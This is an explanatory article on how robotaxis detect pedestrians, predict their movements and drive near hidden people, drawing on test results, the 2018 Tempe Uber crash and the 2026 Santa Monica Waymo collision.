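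Automatic emergency brakes have also struggled in the dark. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, gave its top rating to only four of the first 23 vehicles in its night test (*Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, 2022). IIHS research on real crashes found that these brakes cut pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall but had a negligible effect on dark roads (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025).

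Newer cars are better at avoiding pedestrians in the dark. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring association AAA, describes a track test in which a dummy crossed in front of four recent cars travelling at 40 km/h with low-beam headlights and no street lighting. The cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs, while the 2019 versions of the same models had hit it in all 16.

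In only three of the eight remaining collisions in the newer cars did the car not respond at all. In the other five, it gave a warning and braked, but too late. The Chevrolet Malibu warned its driver 17 to 20 metres before the dummy by day and 9 to 15 metres before it at night. The Toyota Camry warned its driver at about 22 metres in both conditions, so darkness does not necessarily shorten the warning distance.

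### Reflective clothing

AAA repeated its test with the dummy in the fluorescent and reflective clothing that road workers wear. The table shows how many collisions each car avoided in five runs.

| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, high-visibility clothing | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
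| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

High-visibility clothing slightly improved the night result across all four cars, from 12 to 13 collisions avoided. But the Accord neither warned nor braked in any of its five night runs with this clothing. It had responded in three of five with ordinary clothing. If the car had a 60 percent chance of responding in each run regardless of clothing, the chance of no response in five runs would be about 1 percent.

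The insurers' institute found a similar problem in another Honda in a separate test of three 2023 models. It ran the cars at 25 mph, with no road lighting and at two levels of crosswalk lighting, according to Safety+Health. Zino (2025) reports in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* that the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent, while the Subaru Forester hit it only once. Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed at all when the dummy wore clothing with reflective material.

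One plausible explanation is that reflective strips send the headlights' light straight back to the camera. The camera records a few bright bars and little of the body between them, which may look more like road furniture than a person. Lidar does not depend on headlights, but a strong reflection can distort its measurements too. Neither test shows how a robotaxi would respond.

Braking tests are an imperfect measure of detection, as the Tesla results show. The Model 3 gave a warning in all five daytime runs with the dummy in ordinary clothing, but never applied its emergency brakes. The test driver lifted off the accelerator after each warning, and the car's regenerative braking was enough to avoid the dummy in three runs. In the other two, the car hit it at about 26 km/h. The car had detected the dummy every time, so these two collisions were wrong responses under the earlier classification.

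### Skin tone

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) found that research detectors were less precise with darker-skinned pedestrians, which led to widespread concern about driverless cars. They tested two general detectors on one collection of images. In a larger test, Li and colleagues did not find the same pattern in miss rates. Their eight detectors missed 30.2 percent of light-skinned people and 29.7 percent of dark-skinned people in American street images.

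The difference was statistically significant for three of the detectors, all of which missed light-skinned people more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points. At night, the average gap widened to 3.2 points in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

This weakens the claim that detectors generally miss dark-skinned people more often, but it does not rule out bias in a particular system. The test included only 789 dark-skinned people and divided everyone into two broad groups. The choice of detector also mattered far more than skin tone. The general detectors missed 5 to 8 percent of the light-skinned people, while the ones designed for pedestrians missed 43 to 61 percent, probably because their training data came largely from European streets.

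A vehicle that detects all pedestrians equally well may still yield to some less readily than to others. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests whether general-purpose language models show this bias, which earlier research found in human drivers.

### Posture

Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight camera-only research detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors included versions of YOLOv12, a general detector released in 2025. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors missed 22.5 percent of pedestrians on average.

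Their miss rate was 6.3 percentage points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind, and 3 points higher than for people facing the car. This matters because a person seen from the side is often crossing the road. The difference between side and front views nearly disappeared in the two standard YOLOv12 models, so it is avoidable in camera detection.

People with their legs together, who are usually standing still, had a miss rate 6.8 percentage points higher than people with their legs apart or a knee bent. Hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 points, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. Someone standing behind a parked car is therefore harder to detect even when their head and shoulders are in clear view. Every gap kept the same direction when the analysis was repeated with larger human figures only,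 a check that the earlier study of children did not include.

The confidence threshold had a greater effect on the miss rate than any posture. The smaller standard YOLOv12 model missed 5.9 percent of pedestrians with no threshold and 62 percent with a threshold of 0.75. The miss rate of Cascade R-CNN, the best of the eight detectors, rose only from 1.2 to 10.8 percent. A published miss rate therefore means little without the threshold, and comparing detectors fairly also requires their false-alarm rates.

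The study has no separate figure for people who are crouching or lying down. Its leg categories count anyone with a knee bent by more than 12 degrees as walking, which would include people who are crouching.

Minimum heights also exclude many people on the ground. Someone lying across the road is about 30 centimetres high and, with the camera described earlier, would not appear 50 pixels tall until the car was 11 metres away. A firm stop from 40 km/h takes 15.4 metres, so a test with a 50-pixel minimum would leave the person out until the car was too close to stop in time with firm braking.

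### Wheelchairs, pushchairs and scooters

Liu and colleagues collected more than 28,000 images of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes, and divided them into nine categories. The best detectors, YOLOX and Faster R-CNN, reached an average precision of about 49 percent across all categories. When the predicted boxes didn't have to match the labeled ones as closely, Faster R-CNN reached 73.9 percent.

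These scores fall when a detector misclassifies a person as well as when it misses one, so they do not mean that the detectors missed half of the wheelchair users. For example, a detector may find a person in a wheelchair but label them as the person pushing it. That error can still matter because a wheelchair moves differently from a person on foot.

The test conditions were also easier than those on a real street. The camera stood on a four-metre pole in a car park, and the people were graduate students who did not normally use mobility aids. The researchers trained and tested the detectors on video from the same place on the same day. A detector on a car would have a lower viewpoint and would have to detect people and equipment that were not in its training data.

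The nuScenes dataset has labels for wheelchairs, pushchairs and small personal vehicles such as scooters, as well as for animals. Liu and colleagues are therefore not entirely correct in saying that the main driving datasets group people with mobility aids together with other pedestrians. However, the standard nuScenes detection benchmark leaves all of these labels out of the score, so a detector could rank first on it and still miss every wheelchair user in the images.

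### Animals and Tesla's night hours

On 3 October 2026, Tesla extended its robotaxi service in Austin by one hour, to 11 p.m. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), when Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was asked why it could not run later, he replied that the main problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, or "trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark."

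This is a rare public statement by a robotaxi company about what its vehicles have difficulty detecting. OKDIARIO notes that Musk gave no figures and did not make clear whether the 11 p.m. limit depended on solving the problem. He also did not mention any collision with a pet.

The service used to run later. It operated until midnight when it opened in June 2025, according to Digital Trends' *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxi still struggles to see pets at night*, and until 2 a.m. from September 2025, according to Teslarati's *Tesla adjusts one key detail of Robotaxi operations in Austin* (2025). An employee then rode in each car as a safety monitor. Removing those monitors may help explain the shorter hours, though Musk's reply did not mention it.

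The kitten is a hard target for any sensor. In the earlier camera example, a kitten 15 centimetres tall and 30 metres away would be about 9 pixels tall in the image, and its fur may be almost as dark as the road. Darkness affects lidar much less, but with the beam spacing used earlier, only one or two rows of pulses would hit the animal. Digital Trends reports that Waymo's lidar-equipped cars operate around the clock. Waymo therefore accepts the risk of driving at night, but its operating hours are not evidence of how often its cars detect small animals.

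### Objects made to deceive the sensors

Some misses are caused deliberately. Researchers have designed printed patterns that make a detector overlook an object or report one that isn't there. Li and colleagues note that one such project, DeepBillboard, produces roadside advertisements intended to cause steering errors.

Such attacks often succeed in the laboratory but do not always work on cars on sale. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested published attacks on the sign recognition in commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function, but success across the cars was much lower than earlier research had suggested. The researchers tested driver-assistance features, not robotaxis.

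One likely reason that attacks on sign recognition fail is that many of the cars' systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. An attack can hide the sign in most frames and still fail if the car detects it in a few. Laboratory studies often count success frame by frame, so they miss this effect.

Laboratory researchers usually know which detector they are attacking, whereas a manufacturer's software is secret and changes with updates. On the road, the viewing angle, distance and light also change constantly. A printed pattern that fools a camera does not change the shape that lidar measures, although researchers have shown that false light pulses can fool some lidars too.

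A low average success rate for attacks is only partly reassuring for a robotaxi fleet, because an attack that works on one car may work on every car with the same software.

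## Why is it hard to predict what a pedestrian will do next?

A robotaxi that has detected a pedestrian at the kerb still has to predict whether she will step into the road. This is hard because people can change direction much faster than cars can stop. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second takes about two steps a second and can stop or turn within one step. A car travelling at 40 km/h takes 2.8 seconds to stop under firm braking. The software therefore has to predict the pedestrian's next five or six steps, which she may not have decided on yet.

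### How people decide to cross

People crossing in traffic wait for a gap between vehicles that seems long enough, a choice researchers call gap acceptance. Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on this choice in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*. People are more likely to cross the longer the next vehicle will take to arrive. Some studies also found that, when the arrival time is the same, more people cross in front of a faster vehicle, probably because it is farther away.

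Deciding when to cross by a car's distance can be dangerous. A pedestrian who treats 40 metres as safe has 4.8 seconds before a car at 30 km/h reaches her, but only 2.9 seconds at 50 km/h. She needs 2.5 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide, so her margin shrinks from 2.3 seconds to 0.4 at the higher speed.

A robotaxi can measure its own speed and distance precisely, but it can't measure how a pedestrian perceives them or how impatient she is. According to Wang and colleagues, people accept shorter gaps in traffic after a long wait. They often slow down or pause at the kerb while they judge it, and some start to cross, decide the gap is too small and go back. On wide roads in heavy traffic, they may cross one lane at a time, so a person standing still between two lanes may be about to move.

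Motamedi, Marcus and Pitts (2025) note in *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* that pedestrians also take cues from others who are crossing, although it is hard to tell whether they are following each other or responding to the same gap in traffic.

When a vehicle's speed and position don't make clear what it will do, pedestrians look for eye contact or a wave from the driver. A robotaxi's cameras may record a pedestrian's glance, but there is no driver to return it. Her next move can be even harder to predict when a parked van hides her or a police officer is giving hand signals.

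### From a straight line to a set of paths

The simplest prediction method assumes that a person will keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. If p(t) is her latest position and Δ is her movement since the previous measurement, the constant-velocity model predicts her position k steps later as

p(t + k) = p(t) + kΔ.

Learned models are neural networks trained on recorded tracks. They take a person's recent positions, and often those of other people nearby, and usually output several possible paths with probabilities.

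Researchers compare such models with three main error measures:

- Average displacement error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, averaged over every step of the prediction.
- Final displacement error is that distance at the last step only.
- Miss rate, in this context, is the share of cases in which no predicted path ends within a set distance of the person's actual position, often two metres. It has nothing to do with whether a detector found the person.

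It is surprisingly hard to make better predictions than a model that assumes pedestrians will keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) tested this model in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, predicting the paths of 1,950 pedestrians in five places 4.8 seconds ahead. Its average error was 0.39 metres over the whole path and 0.83 metres at the end. The best neural network that output a single path had errors of 0.44 and 0.91 metres.

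This is partly because networks learn how people walk in a particular place. In one of the five scenes, outside a hotel, most people walked at right angles to the usual direction in the other four. A basic network trained on those four had an average error of 2.91 metres at the hotel, compared with 0.27 metres for the straight-line prediction. A robotaxi company that expands to a new city could face a milder version of this problem.

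Learned models appear more accurate when they predict 20 paths and researchers score only the one closest to the pedestrian's actual path. *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared this method with scoring a single predicted path. AgentFormer, one of the learned models, had an average error of 0.23 metres with 20 paths but ranked second to last with one. With a single path, none of the five learned models beat constant velocity, which had an average error of 0.52 metres in this test. A vehicle's planner must act before the correct path can be identified, so the 20-path error overstates how much the model helps with planning.

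Both tests are several years old and used recordings from places such as university campuses and pedestrian zones. They are weak evidence about current commercial software, which has far more training data and can use maps and traffic lights. They also don't show how well any model predicts people at a kerb. The straight-line model is weak there because it predicts that a person standing still will stay still. Even among people already walking, Schöller and colleagues found that its worst prediction in one scene was for someone who made a sudden, sharp turn.

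### How a good average hides a step into the road

Suppose a model predicts that 1,000 people at the kerb will stay where they are. It is correct to within 10 centimetres for 999 of them, but the other person walks into the road at 1.4 metres per second. After 4.8 seconds she is 6.7 metres from her predicted position, and the average error in her predicted position is 3.6 metres. The average error across all 1,000 people is at most 10.4 centimetres.

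A second model that predicted her path as accurately as everyone else's would reduce that average by about a third of a centimetre. A third model that still failed to predict her path, but predicted the waiting people's positions one centimetre more accurately, would reduce it by one centimetre. The third model would have the lowest average error of the three, although only the second would help the car avoid her.

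Miss rate makes the failure easier to find, since it would be 0.1 percent for the first and third models and zero for the second. But a three-metre error along the pavement raises the miss rate as much as a three-metre error into the car's lane.

A large fleet also encounters rare behaviour regularly. If a fleet of 4,000 vehicles, roughly the size of Waymo's, passed 500 kerbside pedestrians per vehicle each day, it would have two million encounters a day. If one pedestrian in a million stepped out unpredictably, the fleet would meet two such cases every day. A single driver who passed 500 pedestrians a day would meet one about every five and a half years.

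The figures of 500 and one in a million are invented, and most of these cases would end harmlessly because the car would be far enough away. The example mainly shows why ordinary test data are inadequate. A collection of 5,000 recorded encounters would almost certainly contain no such case, while a fleet of 20,000 vehicles would meet ten a day.

### Predicting whether someone will cross

Crossing-intention classifiers simplify the problem by predicting only whether a pedestrian will cross, not the exact path she will take. *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) describes a classifier that uses about half a second of video from a car to predict whether a person will start to cross between one and two seconds later. The classifier's inputs include the person's past and predicted positions, the car's speed, and the distances and angles from the person to the road, the pavement and nearby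 vehicles.

Landry and Akhloufi tested it on the two most widely used collections of crossing videos. PIE was filmed in Toronto in clear weather, and JAAD contains 346 clips from North America and Europe. The table also includes PedFormer, an earlier classifier in their comparison, and ADAPT, the classifier in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026).

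| Classifier | Test videos | Accuracy | Crossing pedestrians missed | Crossing predictions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajFusionNet+ | PIE | 93% | 12% | 14% |
| TrajFusionNet+ | JAAD, all pedestrians | 89% | 18% | 35% |
| TrajFusionNet+, trained on both collections | PIE | 88% | 26% | 19% |
| TrajFusionNet+, trained on both collections | JAAD, all pedestrians | 89% | 38% | 30% |
| PedFormer | JAAD, all pedestrians | 93% | 54% | 35% |
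| ADAPT | JAAD, all pedestrians | 91% | 22% | 26% |
| ADAPT | JAAD, behavioural subset | 74% | 8% | 24% |

Accuracy is a poor guide to safety when predicting whether pedestrians will cross. Only about a fifth of the pedestrians in the full JAAD test set cross, so a classifier that always predicted "will not cross" would be about 80 percent accurate. PedFormer was 93 percent accurate but missed more than half of the people who crossed.

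The behavioural subset leaves out people who show no sign of wanting to cross, which removes many easy cases. On this subset, ADAPT's accuracy is only a few points better than always predicting "will cross". Its published rates imply that it wrongly predicted that roughly two thirds of the people who stayed put would cross. A robotaxi that slowed for all of them would take a long time to get through a busy street.

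Other recent results are mixed. *MTF-Net* (2026) reports 93 percent accuracy on both the PIE and JAAD benchmarks, and its model missed 11 to 12 percent of crossing pedestrians. On a different benchmark, PSI 2.0, the classifier in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) missed 19 percent of crossing pedestrians and wrongly predicted that 39 percent of the others would cross.

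TrajFusionNet+ missed many more crossing pedestrians when Landry and Akhloufi trained one version on both the PIE and JAAD collections. They suggest that the earlier versions had each fitted too closely to the one collection they were trained on. But they also had to remove the car's speed from the inputs, because JAAD does not record it as a number. In their other tests, removing speed alone raised the share of crossing pedestrians missed on PIE from 12 to 24 percent, which accounts for most of the increase there. Removing speed did not increase the misses on JAAD, so the combined training is the more likely cause for that collection.

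People drove the cars that recorded the PIE videos, and a driver who expects someone to cross often slows down. The classifier may therefore have relied on the car's speed partly because it reflected the driver's own prediction, which a robotaxi would not have.

Processing time also reduces the benefit of an early warning. TrajFusionNet+ takes 197 milliseconds per prediction on a consumer graphics card, not counting detection and tracking. A lighter version takes 88 milliseconds but is slightly less accurate on PIE.

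### Simulated pedestrians

Pedestrians in recorded video cannot respond to a robotaxi. If a developer replays a recording and the software brakes earlier than the original driver did, the person in it still walks as before, whereas a real pedestrian might see the car slow down and start to cross.

Wang and colleagues built a simulated pedestrian that responds to nearby vehicles. Every 0.3 seconds, their program uses deliberately noisy measurements to estimate how those vehicles are moving, then chooses to stop, walk, run or step back. It adds a delay of about 0.35 seconds to represent the time a person needs to start moving. The researchers trained the program by trial and error in CARLA, a driving simulator, with rewards that balance safety against progress, waiting and effort.

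One simulated pedestrian model reportedly reproduces ten known patterns of behaviour, including impatience, hesitation and abandoned crossings, compared with three for the standard pedestrian in the CARLA driving simulator. Developers can use such a model to simulate thousands of awkward encounters without endangering anyone, and can adjust it to local traffic habits.

The model's main limitation is that its simulated pedestrian learned to make sensible choices with imperfect information, while some of the most dangerous real behaviour is not sensible. A person who is drunk, distracted or in distress may step out even when no calculation of rewards would favour it. So the model's success at reproducing common patterns is only indirect evidence that it covers rare ones.

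### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in unusual detail from the car's data.

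The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) in a 45 mph zone with a safety driver on board. The road was dry and had working street lights. Herzberg was crossing 380 feet (116 metres) from the nearest crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement | Response |
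|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her |
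| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency but suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

Each time the software changed her class, it discarded her tracking history and treated her as a new object. Without earlier positions it could not calculate her speed, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When her class remained the same for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along her lane like a typical vehicle or bicycle, but she was walking across it. If the software had kept her earlier positions, even the constant-velocity model would probably have predicted that she would enter the car's path.

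NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software also assigned pedestrians a crossing goal only near crosswalks. Elsewhere it could predict a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it had continuously classified that person as a pedestrian. Uber should have expected people to cross away from crosswalks, because its operator training covered such crossings. Its test cars had also driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing between junctions.

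The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the car to avoid Herzberg within its braking limits. Uber had programmed the system to suppress braking for one second in such cases because it feared that false alarms would cause violent stops. During that second, the system could check the hazard or the safety driver could take over, but the system did not alert the driver. If the car still could not avoid a collision afterwards, the system would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

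Uber later removed the delay and let the braking force build up four times as fast. By a rough calculation, braking under the new rules from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the collision speed to about 23 mph (37 km/h).

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake might have prevented the collision, but Uber's system switched it off during automated driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movement, and the factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, an independent track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that the system avoided a dummy or slowed the car significantly.

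The safety driver was the last safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. It attributed her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works. It also criticised Uber for rarely checking on its operators and for reducing them from two per car to one.

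The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The NTSB found that Herzberg had methamphetamine in her blood, which may have affected her judgment. That helps explain why she crossed in front of the car, but it does not excuse the software's failure, since drivers have to allow for people whose judgment is impaired.

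After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It then ran the recorded sensor data through the new version. According to Uber, this version classified Herzberg correctly 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The new version also included other changes, so the simulation does not show how much each one contributed.

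### Do people behave differently around driverless cars?

Prediction models learn mostly from people's behaviour around human drivers. If people act differently when the driver's seat is empty, some of that training will be misleading.

Field studies have found no simple change in how pedestrians behave around driverless cars. Motamedi and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which people encountered a car that appeared to have no driver. Most stepped out in front of it without hesitation, but people were more cautious if it drove aggressively. In a 2020 study, pedestrians expected driverless cars to always stop for them, but the researchers observed no clear difference in how pedestrians behaved around driverless and human-driven cars.

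Experiments and surveys give conflicting results. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a French virtual-reality experiment in which 60 people started later and took longer when crossing in front of automated cars. However, they accepted shorter gaps when an automated car gave way in the near lane while a conventional car approached in the far lane. A robotaxi that stops for a pedestrian can therefore lead them to step into the path of a driver who has not stopped.

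In an Australian survey of 493 people, also summarised in *Wait or cross?*, respondents were more willing to take risks in front of automated vehicles than in front of human drivers. Motamedi and colleagues surveyed 212 people and found that their intention to cross depended partly on what other pedestrians were doing and how much control they felt they had. Most of them had little experience of driverless cars and had just watched a two-minute introductory video, so their answers are better evidence of first impressions than of habits on the street.

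External displays are meant to replace the driver's nod or wave, using lights, symbols or text on the outside of the car to show what it is about to do. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) asked 153 people how they would cross with and without such a display. The share who said they would wait for the car to stop before crossing in front of it fell from 41 percent without the display to 30 percent with it.

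That could save people unnecessary waiting, but it could also make them too confident. A display is only as reliable as the software behind it, and it gives no information about the car in the next lane. The survey recorded what people said they would do, so it doesn't show whether displays make real crossings safer.

### Would pedestrians exploit cars that always yield?

Some people fear that pedestrians will take advantage of robotaxis once they learn that the cars always stop. The argument is a simple calculation. Let q be the probability that an approaching car fails to stop, H the harm to the pedestrian if it hits her, and W the cost of waiting. A purely self-interested pedestrian steps out when

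qH < W.

Most pedestrians wait for a car with a human driver because they can't be sure the driver will stop. If they believe that a robotaxi will always stop, they have little reason to wait. On a busy street, a steady stream of pedestrians could then keep the car from moving.

The surveys and the 2016 field study support part of this argument, because many people expect driverless cars to yield and some step out readily. The lack of a clear difference in the 2020 study and the hesitation in virtual reality are evidence against it. The limits of braking also weaken the argument, since stepping out close in front of a moving car remains dangerous however cautious its software is.

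None of these studies can settle the question, because people would learn to exploit the vehicles over months of repeated encounters. Cities where residents pass robotaxis every day would provide a better test, particularly if researchers compared behavior at the same crossings over several years.

The 2016 study suggests that a more assertive driving style might discourage people from stepping out. But a car that edges forward to make pedestrians wait still has to stop for anyone who steps out anyway, and edging forward leaves it less distance to stop if it wrongly predicts that someone will wait. If pedestrians do become bolder, developers will also have to update their prediction models, because models trained on people who wait for human drivers would underestimate how often pedestrians step out.

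## How should the vehicle drive where a pedestrian may be hidden?

Prediction software relies on a person's recorded movement, which it lacks for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. Engineers call it occlusion when one object blocks the sensors' view of another. A robotaxi passing the van has to choose its speed before it can detect whether anyone is there. If someone steps out, that speed can matter more than how quickly the car reacts.

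### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California. The collision happened during drop-off near Grant Elementary School, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026).

The most detailed account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report that draws on video from the school and the robotaxi. The robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth through its right rear door, on the side away from the robotaxi. She then crossed quickly between that vehicle and the tall SUV in front of it, a Chevrolet Suburban.

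The robotaxi braked but still hit her near its right headlight. She had come from its left and crossed most of its width, so another fraction of a second might have let her get clear. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo told NHTSA that the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB described the SUV as queued for the stop sign, although NHTSA noted several double-parked vehicles nearby. Police said she crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

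The NTSB found that the car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo also claims, based on its "peer-reviewed model", that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Both impact speeds come from Waymo alone, as the NTSB has not published one.

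NHTSA asked Waymo for video of the 30 seconds before the collision, along with the car's speed, acceleration and planned path. It also asked how the software detects children and groups of children. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

### What the speeds imply

A car covers some distance before its brakes take effect and more while it slows down. Its total stopping distance is

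d = vt + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, t the response time and a the deceleration. If a pedestrian appears at a shorter distance D, and the car has time to start braking, it hits her at a speed of

u = √(v² − 2a(D − vt)).

Suppose the Waymo car took 0.2 seconds to respond and then braked at 8 metres per second squared, close to the limit on a dry road. At 17 mph, or 7.6 metres per second, it would have travelled 1.5 metres before braking and another 3.2 metres while slowing to 6 mph. The girl would therefore have appeared about 4.7 metres ahead of it. The table shows what would have happened at other speeds if she had appeared at the same distance.

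| Speed when she appears | Distance needed to stop | Result with 4.7 metres of warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2.1 m | Stops 2.5 m short |
| 15 mph | 4.2 m | Stops 0.5 m short |
| 16 mph | 4.6 m | Stops just in time |
| 17 mph | 5.1 m | Hits her at 6 mph |
| 20 mph | 6.8 m | Hits her at 13 mph |
| 25 mph | 10.0 m | Hits her at 21 mph |

The impact speed rises steeply because a car under constant braking loses the same amount of kinetic energy in each metre. At high speed, that is a small share of the car's total kinetic energy, so the car slows little at first and loses most of its speed near the end. At 17 mph, the car was less than half a metre short of the distance it needed to stop.

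These distances are estimates because the braking record is not public, but the overall pattern does not depend much on the assumed response time. If the car took 0.5 seconds to respond, the girl must have appeared about 7 metres ahead. With that much warning, the car would still have stopped in time if it had been travelling at 16 mph, but at 20 mph it would have hit her at about 14 mph.

### The human driver in Waymo's comparison

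Waymo did not name its model, but the description fits NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), the human reference model that its researchers published in 2022. Such a model calculates how an attentive human driver would have responded in the same conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company uses NIEON to help decide whether software is ready to drive without a person on board.

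The model first calculates when the driver would respond. It uses a straight-line equation fitted to data on human drivers who had their eyes on the road:

response time = c + m × ramp-up time.

The ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold. It is long when a car drifts slowly into the lane and short when a child appears from behind an SUV, so the modelled driver responds faster to the child. Lowering the parameter c has much the same effect as choosing quicker drivers from the population. Waymo sets c lower for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, which makes the benchmark harder to beat.

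The model then calculates what the driver would do. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), braking builds up at a constant rate to a maximum. The model also simulates swerving left and right, and Waymo keeps the best of the three outcomes. A real driver would have to choose one without knowing how the others would end.

Waymo runs its own software through the same scenarios and estimates the risk of serious injury in each collision. It counts a collision as a serious injury event if that risk is at least 10 percent for an adult pedestrian or 1.5 percent for a child. To pass, the software must do at least as well as the model on both collisions and serious injury events within each group of scenarios, though not in every individual scenario.

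Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no real driver drives as well as the model, because all drivers sometimes look away from the road. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, serious injury risk fell by 84 percent when the model replaced the driver responding to someone else's surprising action.

Waymo's figures for Santa Monica give a rough idea of how quickly the modelled driver reacted. If the car and the human both braked equally hard from 17 mph, the human started later by

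(u_h² − u_c²)/(2av),

where u_h is the human's impact speed and u_c the car's. This comes to about 0.26 seconds. If the car responded in 0.2 seconds, the human therefore responded in about 0.46.

That is very fast for a person. In a 1977 test described in *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021), drivers took 0.4 to 0.5 seconds to respond to what they saw and another 0.3 to 0.4 seconds to steer. Braking can also require moving a foot between pedals. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) presents a different model of human drivers, which braked about 0.2 seconds sooner without the delay for switching pedals. With that delay, a total of 0.46 seconds would leave only about a quarter of a second to see the girl and decide to brake.

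The stricter setting for pedestrians may explain part of this. The car may also have taken longer than 0.2 seconds to respond, which would make the human's response time longer by the same amount. If the car took 0.5 seconds, the human's time would be a more ordinary 0.76 seconds.

Waymo doesn't seem to have chosen an easy benchmark for reaction time. With 4.7 metres of warning at 17 mph, a driver who needed a full second to react would have hit the girl before braking.

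### Was 17 mph slow enough?

Waymo's comparison starts when the girl comes into view, and Waymo apparently assumes the human driver starts at the same speed as the car. NHTSA (2026) is also looking at what happened before then. On 28 January it opened an investigation into whether the car had shown "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children nearby. The investigation also covers how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, whether they keep to speed limits, and what the car did after the impact.

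Waymo's comparison cannot settle that question, because the company designed its collision avoidance tests to measure how well the software responds to other people's surprising actions. Some scenarios include hidden objects, but a good response in them doesn't show that the car approached at a sensible speed. The exact moment the girl stepped out was surprising, but it was quite foreseeable that a child might cross between cars outside a school at 8:30 in the morning.

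By the same arithmetic, the modelled human would have stopped before reaching the girl if driving at 12 mph instead of 17, even with the slower response. Driving 5 mph slower would have helped her more than reacting a quarter of a second faster.

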